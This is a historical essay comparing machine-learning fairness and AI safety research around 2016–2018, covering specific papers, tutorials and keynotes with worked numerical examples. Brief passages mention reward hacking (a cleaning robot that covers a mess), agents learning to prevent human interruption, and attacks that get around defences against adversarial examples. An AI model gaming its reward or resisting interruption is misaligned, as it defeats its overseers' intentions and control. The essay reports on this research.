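Two of the five papers that ICML honoured in 2018 were about fairness. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) shared the best paper award with a paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (ICML, 2018), which showed how to get around defences against adversarial examples, a subject that safety researchers also considered their own. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) was one of three runners-up. ICML scheduled both fairness papers in one session on 11 July, three days before the last FAT/ML workshop opened in the same city.

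The number of fairness papers is harder to establish than their prestige. A cautious count can include any paper that is mainly about unfair treatment of people or social groups and is either described in this section or cited as a NIPS or ICML publication by one of the two honoured papers.

| Conference | Minimum number | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 3 | Hardt and colleagues; Bolukbasi and colleagues; Joseph and colleagues on learning by trial and error |
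| ICML 2017 | 1 | Jabbari and colleagues on reinforcement learning |
| NIPS 2017 | 3 | Kusner and colleagues and Kilbertus and colleagues on causal reasoning; Pleiss and colleagues on calibration |
| ICML 2018 | 2 | Liu and colleagues; Hashimoto and colleagues |

The true totals were higher. Hashimoto and colleagues cite as preprints two more papers that appeared at ICML 2018, one by Michael Kearns and colleagues and one by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The count also can't show growth from year to year, because authors cite only the work they need and because the count stops before NeurIPS 2018. Three papers were about 0.5% of the 568 at NIPS 2016, so fairness would have been a small subject there even if the real number was several times larger. The awards are better evidence than the count that the field's leading researchers took fairness seriously.

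### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

Most fairness research before 2018 judged a decision at the moment someone made it. Liu and colleagues asked what happens to the borrowers afterwards. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is:

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

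The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when the probability of repayment, *p*, is two-thirds. Anyone less likely to repay can expect to be worse off with the loan. At *p* = 0.6, the average loss is 15 points.

The bank has its own break-even point. If it earns one unit from each repaid loan and loses four from each default, its expected profit per loan is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, since a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under that assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, because it refuses everyone whom a loan would be likely to harm.

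A fairness rule can remove this accidental protection. In a small group of 100 applicants, for example, 30 people repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.3. In a larger group of 900, 540 people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.3. The profit-seeking bank lends to 30% of the small group and 60% of the large one. The 30 borrowers in the small group gain 52.5 points each on average, which raises the group's average score by 15.75.

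If the law requires demographic parity, the bank could refuse good customers in the large group, but it loses less by raising the small group's lending rate to 60%. It therefore lends to the 30 people with *p* = 0.6, who lose 15 points each on average, and the small group's average gain falls to 11.25 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because the group does worse than it would have with no fairness rule. If those 30 people had repaid with probability 0.4, they would have lost 60 points each on average, and the group would have suffered active harm, with its average score falling by 2.25 points.

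Liu and colleagues used the credit data that Hardt's team had prepared, but compared only black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on them as profit-seeking. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered their average score.

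Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so these results do not support a general case against fairness rules. Neither rule is always better, and equal opportunity can result in fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than profit-seeking would. If a bank systematically underestimates how likely a group is to repay, the rules help in more cases, because they lead it to lend to people it should have approved anyway.

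The model also treats a refusal as harmless. But a person who needs a car to reach a new job may be hurt more by a refusal than by a 15-point drop in their credit score. Liu and colleagues explain how to include this harm, but someone has to estimate it. They also suggest a different policy, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. This addresses the outcome directly, but it only works if the bank can predict how its loans will affect people.

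Demographic parity is a measurable substitute for a group's welfare, and a bank can satisfy it while making the group poorer. Liu and colleagues did not compare this with the cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering the mess, but a safety researcher would probably recognise the problem.

Later researchers tried to build the long-term effect into training. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) presented an algorithm and proved that its chance of producing a classifier with an unfair long-term impact is below a tolerance the user chooses, such as 5%. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how such methods estimate a new rule's impact from an old rule's results, using importance sampling to give some past cases more weight. If the old rule approved one type of applicant 20% of the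 time and the new one would approve 40%, each approved case counts twice. The calculation requires records of what eventually happened to people, which a lender may have to wait years to get.

### Protecting a minority that nobody has labelled

To apply equal opportunity or demographic parity, a developer has to know which group each person belongs to. A company that runs a speech recogniser usually doesn't know its users' ethnic backgrounds or accents. Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a way to protect a minority without that information.

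Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can serve a small group badly while barely raising the average. The group's results can then get even worse, because people who get poor results stop using the product and the company trains the next version on those who remain. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of 1,000 that the model served about equally well. Random fluctuations were enough to make its performance unequal, and after 500 rounds one group had almost nobody left.

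Their solution was distributionally robust optimisation. The developer imagines many populations that differ somewhat from the real one and chooses the model whose highest loss across them is smallest. If the range of populations is wide enough, one of them consists entirely of the minority. A model that does well in the worst case must then do reasonably well for the minority, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to it.

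The developer does have to choose the smallest share of the population that the method should protect. If that share is *α*, a sufficient range, on the scale that Hashimoto and colleagues used, is:

*r* = (1/*α* − 1)²

For a minority of 20%, *r* is 16, and for one of 10% it is 81. Protecting smaller groups therefore means preparing for populations that differ much more from the observed one.

In practice, the training procedure ignores every loss below a threshold *η* and squares the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. Suppose 90 of 100 users belong to a majority and 10 to a minority, and *η* is 0.15.

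| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each majority user | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss for each minority user | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average loss | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average squared excess over 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.0045 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, which has the lower average loss. The robust procedure selects model 2, using only the 100 individual losses and no group labels.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete program. Using 366,361 tweets, they trained versions of the program on different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. They then recruited 1,000 online workers, each of whom retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one version. The researchers used the results to simulate a changing user base. In the simulation, the robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing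 to keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The figures for the majority fell slightly. The researchers assigned the dialects, so workers were not necessarily typing in their own, and the study did not observe real users staying or leaving over time.

The method's philosophical basis was John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well it treats the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues accepted that the objections to Rawls also apply to their method, including the complaint that he was too averse to risk. They also considered it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. In those settings it matters who the people with the highest losses are, and they may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

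Hashimoto's team gave the worst-served cases more influence, which also conflicts with another kind of robustness. At the 2015 symposium, a panellist had recommended robust loss functions, some of which limit the influence of unusual records in case they are errors. Capping the losses on such records makes the model neglect real people if the records come from a minority, but increasing their weight helps the attack if they come from a saboteur. Without labels, minority records and malicious ones can look alike, and Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether one algorithm can handle both.

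### Safety money and a borrowed method

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge funding from an Open Philanthropy Project award, probably the grant described in *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). Liang, the last of the four authors, had helped to organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". The grant provided $1,337,600 over four years for him and three graduate students to research AI safety and alignment. Open Philanthropy classed it under potential risks from advanced AI and wanted, among other things, to train younger safety researchers. Liang's planned topics included adversarial attacks, verification, models that can indicate when they are uncertain, and natural-language instructions, but not fairness.

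If this was the award, money that a funder had set aside for risks from advanced AI paid for one of the best-known fairness papers of 2018. The subject was a reasonable extension of the plan, because a population made up only of the minority is an extreme case of distributional shift, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Yishay Mansour had also presented a worst-case approach at the workshop that Liang helped run in Barcelona.

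The method itself, though, came from statistics and operations research. Hashimoto and colleagues cite work from those fields for it, and one of the colleagues, Hongseok Namkoong, had already worked on efficient versions with John Duchi. They cite no safety papers. They do cite a paper by Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, but it is about speech recognition. The fairness and safety communities therefore shared people and probably money, and both could use the mathematics, but neither had developed it.

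Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,500,000 for Liang's safety and alignment research in 2021. It later recommended $250,000 for his work on advanced AI, for a project that the grant description said would test language models for "capabilities, safety, and fairness".

### The safety papers of 2016 and 2017

By similarly cautious counts, safety researchers had about as many papers in the main programme as fairness researchers. Krakovna selected two from NIPS 2016 as relevant to long-term safety, and described four in her 2017 report for the Future of Life Institute. She chose the papers herself, so these counts are also minimums.

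One of the two papers from 2016, by Matteo Turchetta and colleagues, dealt with exploring an unknown environment without entering a situation that cannot be undone. The other, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, described value alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

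The game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot watches a person act and works out the person's goal. Suppose a gardener likes roses most and tulips almost as much. Working alone, she would go straight to the roses, and a robot watching her would learn nothing about the tulips. If she knows that the robot is learning, she may do better by tending both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is not the best strategy in such a game. They also reduced the search for the best pair of strategies to a problem with a single decision-maker, and gave an approximate way to solve it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, summarises the main results.

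The game includes only one person, with one set of goals. A robot that learned a lender's goals perfectly would pursue equal treatment of the applicants only if that were one of the lender's goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues followed this work with *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which presents a method that leads an agent to go around lava even though it never encountered lava in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the designer is likely to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Krakovna found the results encouraging but pointed out that the test environments were very simple.

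Two other papers on her 2017 list extended older problems. Kareem Amin and colleagues studied how to infer preferences that stay the same across many tasks, such as a wish to avoid injuries. El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues studied interruptions when several agents interact. A self-driving car might not resist when someone stops it, but it could still learn to keep people from stopping the car in front, because that delays it too.

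*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, was the paper with the largest practical influence. They wanted to teach an agent behaviour that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate, such as a simulated backflip. A person chooses the better of two short clips of the agent in action, and a second model learns a reward function from those choices. The agent trains on the learned reward, and the cycle repeats.

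*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, gives the formula that connects rewards to choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the American minimum wage.

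Developers now call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has become a standard part of training chatbots. *B-Pref* warns that the formula treats people's mistakes as random, so a systematic bias in their choices could cause the model to learn the wrong reward.

A fairness researcher might also have noticed that the formula can lead an agent to ignore a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. A single reward function fitted to their choices scores short answers about 0.85 points higher, and an agent that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers. The minority's preference narrows the gap but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Hashimoto and colleagues had criticised average loss for a similar reason, since a model can have a low average loss while serving a minority badly.

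### Who cited whom

The fairness and safety papers rarely cite each other. Hardt, Liu, Hashimoto and their colleagues cite each other's work, Dwork and her co-authors, and lawyers and economists, but no safety research. The safety papers are closely linked by citations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their 2016 paper on the cooperative game, and both *Inverse Reward Design* and the paper by Christiano and colleagues cite that paper and *Concrete Problems*.

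Liu and all her co-authors worked in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, at the same university as Hadfield-Menell and Russell, so geography does not explain the separation. Funding does not fully explain it either, because Open Philanthropy supported both *Inverse Reward Design* and Hashimoto's work.

Much of the later research stayed within the same two lines. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) extends worst-case methods to unreliable group labels and cites Hashimoto and colleagues with other fairness research. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites both of Hadfield-Menell's papers with other work on learning rewards. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, is an exception. It cites both Hardt's paper and Hadfield-Menell's paper on the cooperative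 game, which were published in the same NIPS volume.

Some of the researchers also began to write together. At FAT* 2019, Hardt presented *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* with John Miller, Smitha Milli and Dragan. Milli and Dragan had both co-written *Inverse Reward Design*. The four studied people who change their behaviour to get a better decision, such as applicants who take out a third credit card because a lender favours people with three. A lender can respond by raising its standards, but good borrowers then have to work harder to qualify, and this burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

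## The fairness tutorial and the bias keynote at NIPS 2017

NIPS 2017 opened in Long Beach on Monday 4 December with a day of tutorials, including one on fairness by Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. The next day, Kate Crawford gave an invited talk called "The Trouble with Bias", which had a larger machine learning audience than any previous workshop on fairness.

Hanna Wallach, who had helped organise the fairness workshop in Lille, was one of the conference's programme chairs that year. According to Microsoft's *Debugging data*, she and her co-chairs had introduced the new subject area for papers on fairness, accountability and transparency. Wallach and Crawford worked in the same Microsoft laboratory and had just written a paper with Barocas and Aaron Shapiro for a conference on the history of computing. Crawford lists it as "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms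 in Machine Learning". The tutorial and the keynote thus came from one small circle, and Wallach's position may have helped that circle reach the main stage.

### Statistics, causality and measurement

In *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning*, Barocas and Hardt (2017) offered a "coherent toolkit" with three perspectives, without promising to settle what fairness is. They expected each perspective to reveal something the others missed.

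The statistical perspective starts from a table of past cases that lists each person's group *A*, actual outcome *Y* and prediction *Ŷ*. In *CS 294*, a course at Berkeley that autumn, Hardt (2017) called a fairness criterion "observational" if it depends only on how such quantities are distributed. Most of the proposed criteria are versions of three basic ones.

| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | In symbols |
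|---|---|---|
| Independence | The share of people who get each label | *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 given *A*) |
| Separation (equalized odds) | The share who get each label among people with the same outcome | *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 given *Y* and *A*) |
| Sufficiency | The share who have each outcome among people with the same label | *P*(*Y* = 1 given *Ŷ* and *A*) |

Independence is another name for demographic parity. Separation matters most to a defendant who would not reoffend, while sufficiency matters most to the judge, who sees only the defendant's risk label.

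Hardt's students also looked at equal accuracy, which seems simpler than any of these but treats all mistakes alike. An employer that rejects qualified women can lower its accuracy for men to the same level by hiring unqualified men.

### Why the criteria conflict

The formula that Chouldechova had presented at the 2016 fairness workshop explains why separation and sufficiency conflict. It follows from counting people. Let *p* be a group's base rate (the share who reoffend), PPV the precision (the share of high-risk labels that are correct) and FNR the false-negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom the score misses). The share of the group who reoffend and are labelled high-risk is then *p* × (1 − FNR). The ratio of wrong to correct high-risk labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so the share of the group wrongly labelled high-risk is *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the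 share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.7 and a false-negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 150 | 60 |
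| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as those in the second. The gap depends on the difference in base rates. If the second group's base rate were 0.45, its false-positive rate would be about 24.5%.

Hardt showed in his lecture that a score cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency just by making every high-risk label correct, which brings both false-positive rates to zero. Sufficiency applies to the low-risk label as well. If the score still misses 30% of reoffenders, 650 people in the first group are labeled low-risk, of whom 150 (23%) reoffend. In the second group, 860 people get that label and 60 (7%) reoffend. A judge who released everyone with a low-risk label would be taking a much larger risk with the first group. When base rates differ, only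 a perfect predictor can satisfy both criteria.

Independence conflicts with both of the others. Suppose sufficiency holds, and in every group 60% of people labeled high-risk and 10% of people labeled low-risk reoffend. If 40% of each group gets the high-risk label, then each group's base rate must be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. Groups with different base rates therefore cannot get the label equally often. Now suppose separation holds instead, and the score labels 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else high-risk in every group. It then gives the label to 45% of a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 30% of a group with a base rate of 20%. The two shares can match only if the score labels reoffenders and other people high-risk at the same rate, which would make it useless.

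Hardt's example was the dispute over risk scores used in American courts, in which each side had argued from a different observational criterion. More data of the same kind could not have settled which criterion a court should care about.

Later researchers have asked how closely a system can satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Hertweck and Räz define degrees of fairness in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, and Benger and Ligett study relaxed versions of separation and sufficiency in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. Their approach is useful to a regulator who can tolerate small departures from the criteria, but someone still has to decide how large a departure to allow.

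### What the numbers stand for

The causal perspective is about how the differences in the records arose, which no observational criterion can reveal. The measurement perspective is about whether the records mean what people think they mean. In his course, Hardt had called the usual set-up "a fragile abstraction". A person's group may be unknown or misreported, and the recorded outcome is often a poor substitute for the one that matters.

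Suppose 40% of people in each of two districts commit another crime, but the police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The base rates in the arrest records are then 20% and 10%. Chouldechova's formula still applies, but *p* now depends partly on policing, and a developer who equalises error rates using the recorded outcomes will build the difference in policing into the score.

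The choice of scale matters too. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites the tutorial for this point and gives the example of Netflix, which replaced ratings of one to five stars with "likes". If 100 viewers each give a film three stars, its average is 3. A film that gets five stars from 60 viewers and one star from 40 has an average of 3.4. But if everyone who gave at least three stars would have clicked "like", the first film gets 100 likes and the second gets 60, which reverses the ranking.

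Instructors soon used the tutorial's material in ordinary courses. In *Intro to Fairness + Bias in Classification*, Aameri and Allin (2020) credit the tutorial and Hardt's course as sources for a lecture in an introductory AI course at Toronto.

### The case against the definitions

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel of Stanford taught a more sceptical tutorial at ICML in July 2018. According to ICML's *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, they held that nearly all the prominent definitions of fairness had "subtle shortcomings" that could do serious harm if the definitions were used as objectives. While Barocas and Hardt had shown that one system usually cannot satisfy all the criteria, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that a system could satisfy one of them perfectly and still treat people badly.

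They developed the argument in a paper published the same year, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which mainly criticized the comparison of error rates. Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (detained) | 500 | 100 |
| People with a 20% risk (released) | 500 | 900 |
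| Detained people who would not reoffend | 200 | 40 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 600 | 760 |
| False-positive rate | 33% | 5% |

The court has applied one standard to everybody, and its estimates are exactly right. The false-positive rates differ only because more people in the first group are above the threshold. To equalise them, the court would have to release some people with a 60% risk, or detain people in the second group with a 20% risk, which would help nobody in the first group.

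Sufficiency does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose half the residents of a district repay loans 90% of the time and the other half repay 50% of the time. A lender that looks only at the address will give everyone a score of 70%, which is correct on average. If it lends only to people who score above 80%, it refuses every reliable borrower in the district, even though it could have identified them by asking about their income. Leaving out the protected attribute is not enough to make a score fair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex will overstate the risk for women.

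Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. The weak point of that policy is the estimate. The court in the example above knew the true risks, but a real court has to estimate them from arrest records. If the police make more arrests in one district, a single threshold will be stricter towards the people who live there. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognised the problem of biased labels, so they disagreed with Barocas and Hardt mainly about whether a gap in error rates is a good reason to suspect unfairness or simply what one should expect when groups differ.

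Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had taken a third view at the first FAT* conference that February. In *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2018), he told computer scientists that the large number of definitions was "to be celebrated, not shunned". He thought each one expressed different values and that mathematics could not decide between them. This view fits the dispute over court scores well, but it is less help to a judge, who still has to use one score.

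### "The Trouble with Bias"

Crawford spoke the day after the Long Beach tutorial and used no equations. According to the NeurIPS abstract for her talk, *The Trouble with Bias*, part of the trouble is that the word's meaning changes from one discipline to another. In her history of the word, as summarised by Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site, a bias was a slanting line in the 14th century and an undue prejudice in the 16th, and by the 20th statisticians were using the word for a systematic difference between a sample and a population. Machine learning researchers also use it for the error of a model that is too simple for its data, while lawyers use it for a judgement based on preconceptions instead of an impartial look at the facts.

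A system can therefore be unbiased in the statistical sense and still be biased in the legal sense. Crawford's example was "stop and frisk", the police practice of stopping and searching people on suspicion. Abel (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Notes*, recorded her figures as roughly 4.5 million stops, with black or Hispanic people making up 83% of those stopped. A model trained on records of these stops could predict without statistical bias whom the police would stop next. But if the officers chose people unfairly, the model would reproduce their choices.

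For the rest of the talk, Crawford treated bias as a skew that causes harm and distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]* quotes her. She imagined a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Such harms happen at a definite moment and are fairly easy to count, which is one reason most research had concentrated on them. All the criteria in the tutorial's statistical part apply to decisions like the bank's.

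Representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", even if nobody loses a loan or a job. These harms build up slowly through people's beliefs about each other and are much harder to measure. Crawford divided them into five types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The system ties a group to a fixed role | Google turned Turkish sentences with no gender into "she is a nurse" and "he is a doctor" |
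| Recognition | The system fails to see members of a group properly | Camera software treated Asian faces as blinking |
| Denigration | The system produces an insulting label or phrase | Google's search box completed "jews should" with "be wiped out" |
| Under-representation | A group hardly appears | An image search for chief executives showed one woman, at the very bottom |
| Ex-nomination | The dominant group counts as normal and goes unnamed | An invented case: captions that read "doctor" for a white man and "black doctor" for his colleague |

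The two kinds of harm can be connected. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and choose someone else. Crawford thought the association with crime was harmful even if no employer saw the advertisement, because it affected how people understood black Americans.

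Crawford went further and called representational harm the root of all allocative harm. That is probably too strong. As Aaron Roth had pointed out at the law symposium, a bank may refuse good borrowers simply because it has lent to few people like them. Crawford could answer that prejudice explains why the bank lent to so few, which is sometimes true, but the group may also be new to the country or just small.

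### The limits of technical repair

Engineers could address such problems by improving a system's accuracy, blocking offensive results, balancing the groups in the data, or removing unwanted associations, which Crawford called "scrub to neutral". The word-embedding correction from NIPS 2016 took the last approach. Crawford wanted more technical work, but asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work?"

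The image search example shows why she asked. If six in every 100 chief executives are women, a search engine could show 6% women to match the present, 50% to match the population, or a figure in between. The first figure is the most accurate, but it also repeats the result of past discrimination to every child who looks up what a chief executive is. Somebody has to decide what the pictures are for before a model can be trained to show the right mix.

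Projects that reuse a dataset inherit decisions like this. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection for testing face recognition, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Its pictures came from news stories, so it reflected who was in the news. A program that did well on it could still do badly for most of the world's women.

Crawford objected most deeply to classification itself. She described a 17th-century scheme with eleven genders, including gods, goddesses and inanimate objects, and noted that Facebook had gone from two genders to 56 in four years, according to Domino's *On Ingesting Kate Crawford's "The Trouble with Bias"*. Categories that look natural at one time look arbitrary later, but software can keep them in use. She also discussed a recent attempt to detect sexual orientation from photographs, and programs that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces. The harm comes from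 sorting people in that way at all, so better data would not make these acceptable.

She ended with three recommendations:

- Researchers should practise "fairness forensics". This included trials on different populations before a system's release, and records of who built a training dataset and whom it left out.
- They should work seriously with people from other fields.
- They should think harder about the ethics of classification, including who wants the categories and why. Her example was René Carmille, a French official who sabotaged a wartime census that could have helped to send people to death camps.

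The first of these led within months to a practical proposal, "Datasheets for Datasets", which Crawford, Wallach, Timnit Gebru and four others presented at the last FAT/ML workshop in July 2018. They proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining how and why its makers put it together, much as an electronic component comes with a sheet listing its properties. The other two recommendations are harder to check, since inviting a sociologist to a conference doesn't mean anyone will change a model because of what she says.

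### Reception and later refinements

The talk was well received. Abel, a doctoral student at Brown University, listed it among his four highlights of the conference. Boing Boing (2017) called it "a brilliant tour", and the news report that the AI Now Institute republished described "an ethical wake-up call". But people who disliked the talk had less reason to write about it. According to Abel, the topic people discussed all week was Ali Rahimi's complaint that machine learning had become a kind of alchemy and needed more rigour.

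The distinction between two harms is still widely used, but researchers have changed it in several ways. Dobbe and colleagues accepted it in 2018 and argued that fairness research also took too narrow a view of the sources of bias. Besides bias already in the data, they wanted researchers to study technical bias, which designers introduce when they represent people as numbers, and emergent bias, which appears once a system is in use, as in the feedback loop of predictive policing.

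In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett, Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Wallach reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that researchers were using the terms loosely. The papers often gave vague reasons for calling something biased, and their measurements often did not fit the harms that motivated the work. For instance, a team might warn about unfair hiring and then measure only the distance between words in an embedding.

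Some harms do not clearly fit either of Crawford's two categories. A speech recogniser that often fails for people with one accent wastes their time, but it does not refuse them a loan or necessarily spread an image of them. In 2023 Renee Shelby and colleagues proposed a scheme of five categories, which kept both of Crawford's and put this kind of failure in its own category, quality-of-service harm.

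Representational harm has been the harder of the two to define. Jennifer Chien and David Danks argued in 2024 that definitions should cover effects on people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behavior. A year later, Emily Corvi, Wallach and colleagues separated the act a language model's output performs, such as stereotyping, from its effects on readers. This makes the act easier to measure but leaves open how much lasting damage a stereotype does, which Crawford's argument depends heavily on.

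### What the safety researchers heard

In her report for the Future of Life Institute, Viktoriya Krakovna listed the keynote and the security workshops as highlights of near-term AI safety. She described the keynote as being about "neglected problems in AI fairness."

This could be read as a sign of common purpose. Krakovna was writing for people interested in long-term safety, and she recommended a talk by Crawford, who had called their main worry a distraction. Her word "neglected" also shows that she had noticed what was new in the talk. Crawford's pre-release trials would suit safety researchers as well as fairness researchers, since both want to find a system's faults before the public does.

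But the label fits the talk badly. Crawford had described representational harm as a long-term process, so "near-term" applies only in the sense that the systems already existed. "Safety" also fits poorly if it means making a system do what people intend. A program that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs may do exactly what its makers intended, and Crawford objected to the intention. Krakovna mentioned the keynote in part of a sentence and left out the two harms, while she explained several papers on value alignment in detail. Crawford does not describe her subject as safety in any of the written accounts of the talk.

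Krakovna also had a reason to define the field broadly. She had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in its later podcast *Navigating AI Safety*, she said safety had been less mainstream three years before. If fairness counts as safety, a fairness keynote is evidence of safety's progress. Her definition was certainly friendly and may not have been calculated, but it looks more like one community describing another in its own terms than like two communities with a shared aim.

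They came a little closer at that week's symposium on interpretable machine learning. Krakovna suggested that researchers could look inside an agent for a representation of its off-switch and check whether it affects the agent's decisions. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, a colleague of Crawford and Wallach, was due to describe, apparently at the same symposium, an experiment on whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Both wanted models that people could understand. Krakovna thought understanding would matter less if systems never made mistakes, but a rejected applicant would still need an explanation.

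Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, gave his keynote on the Wednesday. He began with a video of a robot doing housework while a person controlled it remotely, to show that robots had the hardware they needed but lacked the intelligence. Most of the talk was about helping robots learn faster. According to a second article from Packt Hub, he ended with other challenges, including safe learning and value alignment. Once people had built very capable machines, he said, "it might be important that they actually care about what we care about".

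Abbeel already belonged to the safety community, at least in part, so his keynote does not show that the wider field was taking up safety. He had co-written the papers on the cooperative game and on inverse reward design, and in 2016 he had given a NIPS workshop talk, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, on preventing accidents while a robot learns. His keynote did present the safety community's main problem to thousands of people who had come to hear about robots.

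Neither of the two accounts of Abbeel's talk mentions Crawford, who had spoken on the same stage the day before, but her question about neutrality applies to his closing remark. He spoke of what "we" care about, as if people agreed. Crawford had spent most of an hour on systems that served some people's idea of normal and harmed others. A robot that learned to care about what its designers care about could harm people in the same way.

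The best evidence of contact between fairness and safety research is a short article by Dobbe and colleagues, all at Berkeley, which cites the tutorial, the keynote and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The article names safety and fairness together as values that designers should protect. It takes its account of measurement from Barocas and Hardt, and "fairness forensics" from Crawford. It cites *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, once, in the opening paragraph, for the general point that badly designed systems can behave in harmful ways nobody intended. Dobbe and colleagues took the mathematics of feedback, which safety researchers were also studying, from control engineering, whose methods keep aircraft and power grids stable.

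## Causal models in fairness and safety research

Both communities also used causal models, which are diagrams and equations that show how some things cause others. At NIPS 2017, fairness researchers presented two ways of using causal models to define discrimination, and Barocas and Hardt devoted one of the three parts of their tutorial to causality. From 2019, safety researchers at DeepMind used causal models to work out what an artificial agent has a reason to do. They then applied their results to one of the NIPS definitions.

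### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

In a causal graph, nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose an entrance test is biased against one group of applicants, and belonging to that group has no effect on ability. The graph then has an arrow from "group" to "score" and another from "ability" to "score", but none between "group" and "ability".

The arrows show what affects what, and structural equations add by how much. Let *A* be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else:

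score = ability − 10*A*

A member with an ability of 70 scores 60. The college sees the score and the group but not the ability, which is a background variable.

An intervention, unlike an observation, sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model alone. Someone who looks up applicants with a score of 60 learns their ability, which is 70 for members and 60 for everyone else. If a clerk overwrites every score with 60, nobody's ability changes, but the scores no longer carry information about it. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into "score". Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most of this research uses, writes the intervention as do(score = 60).

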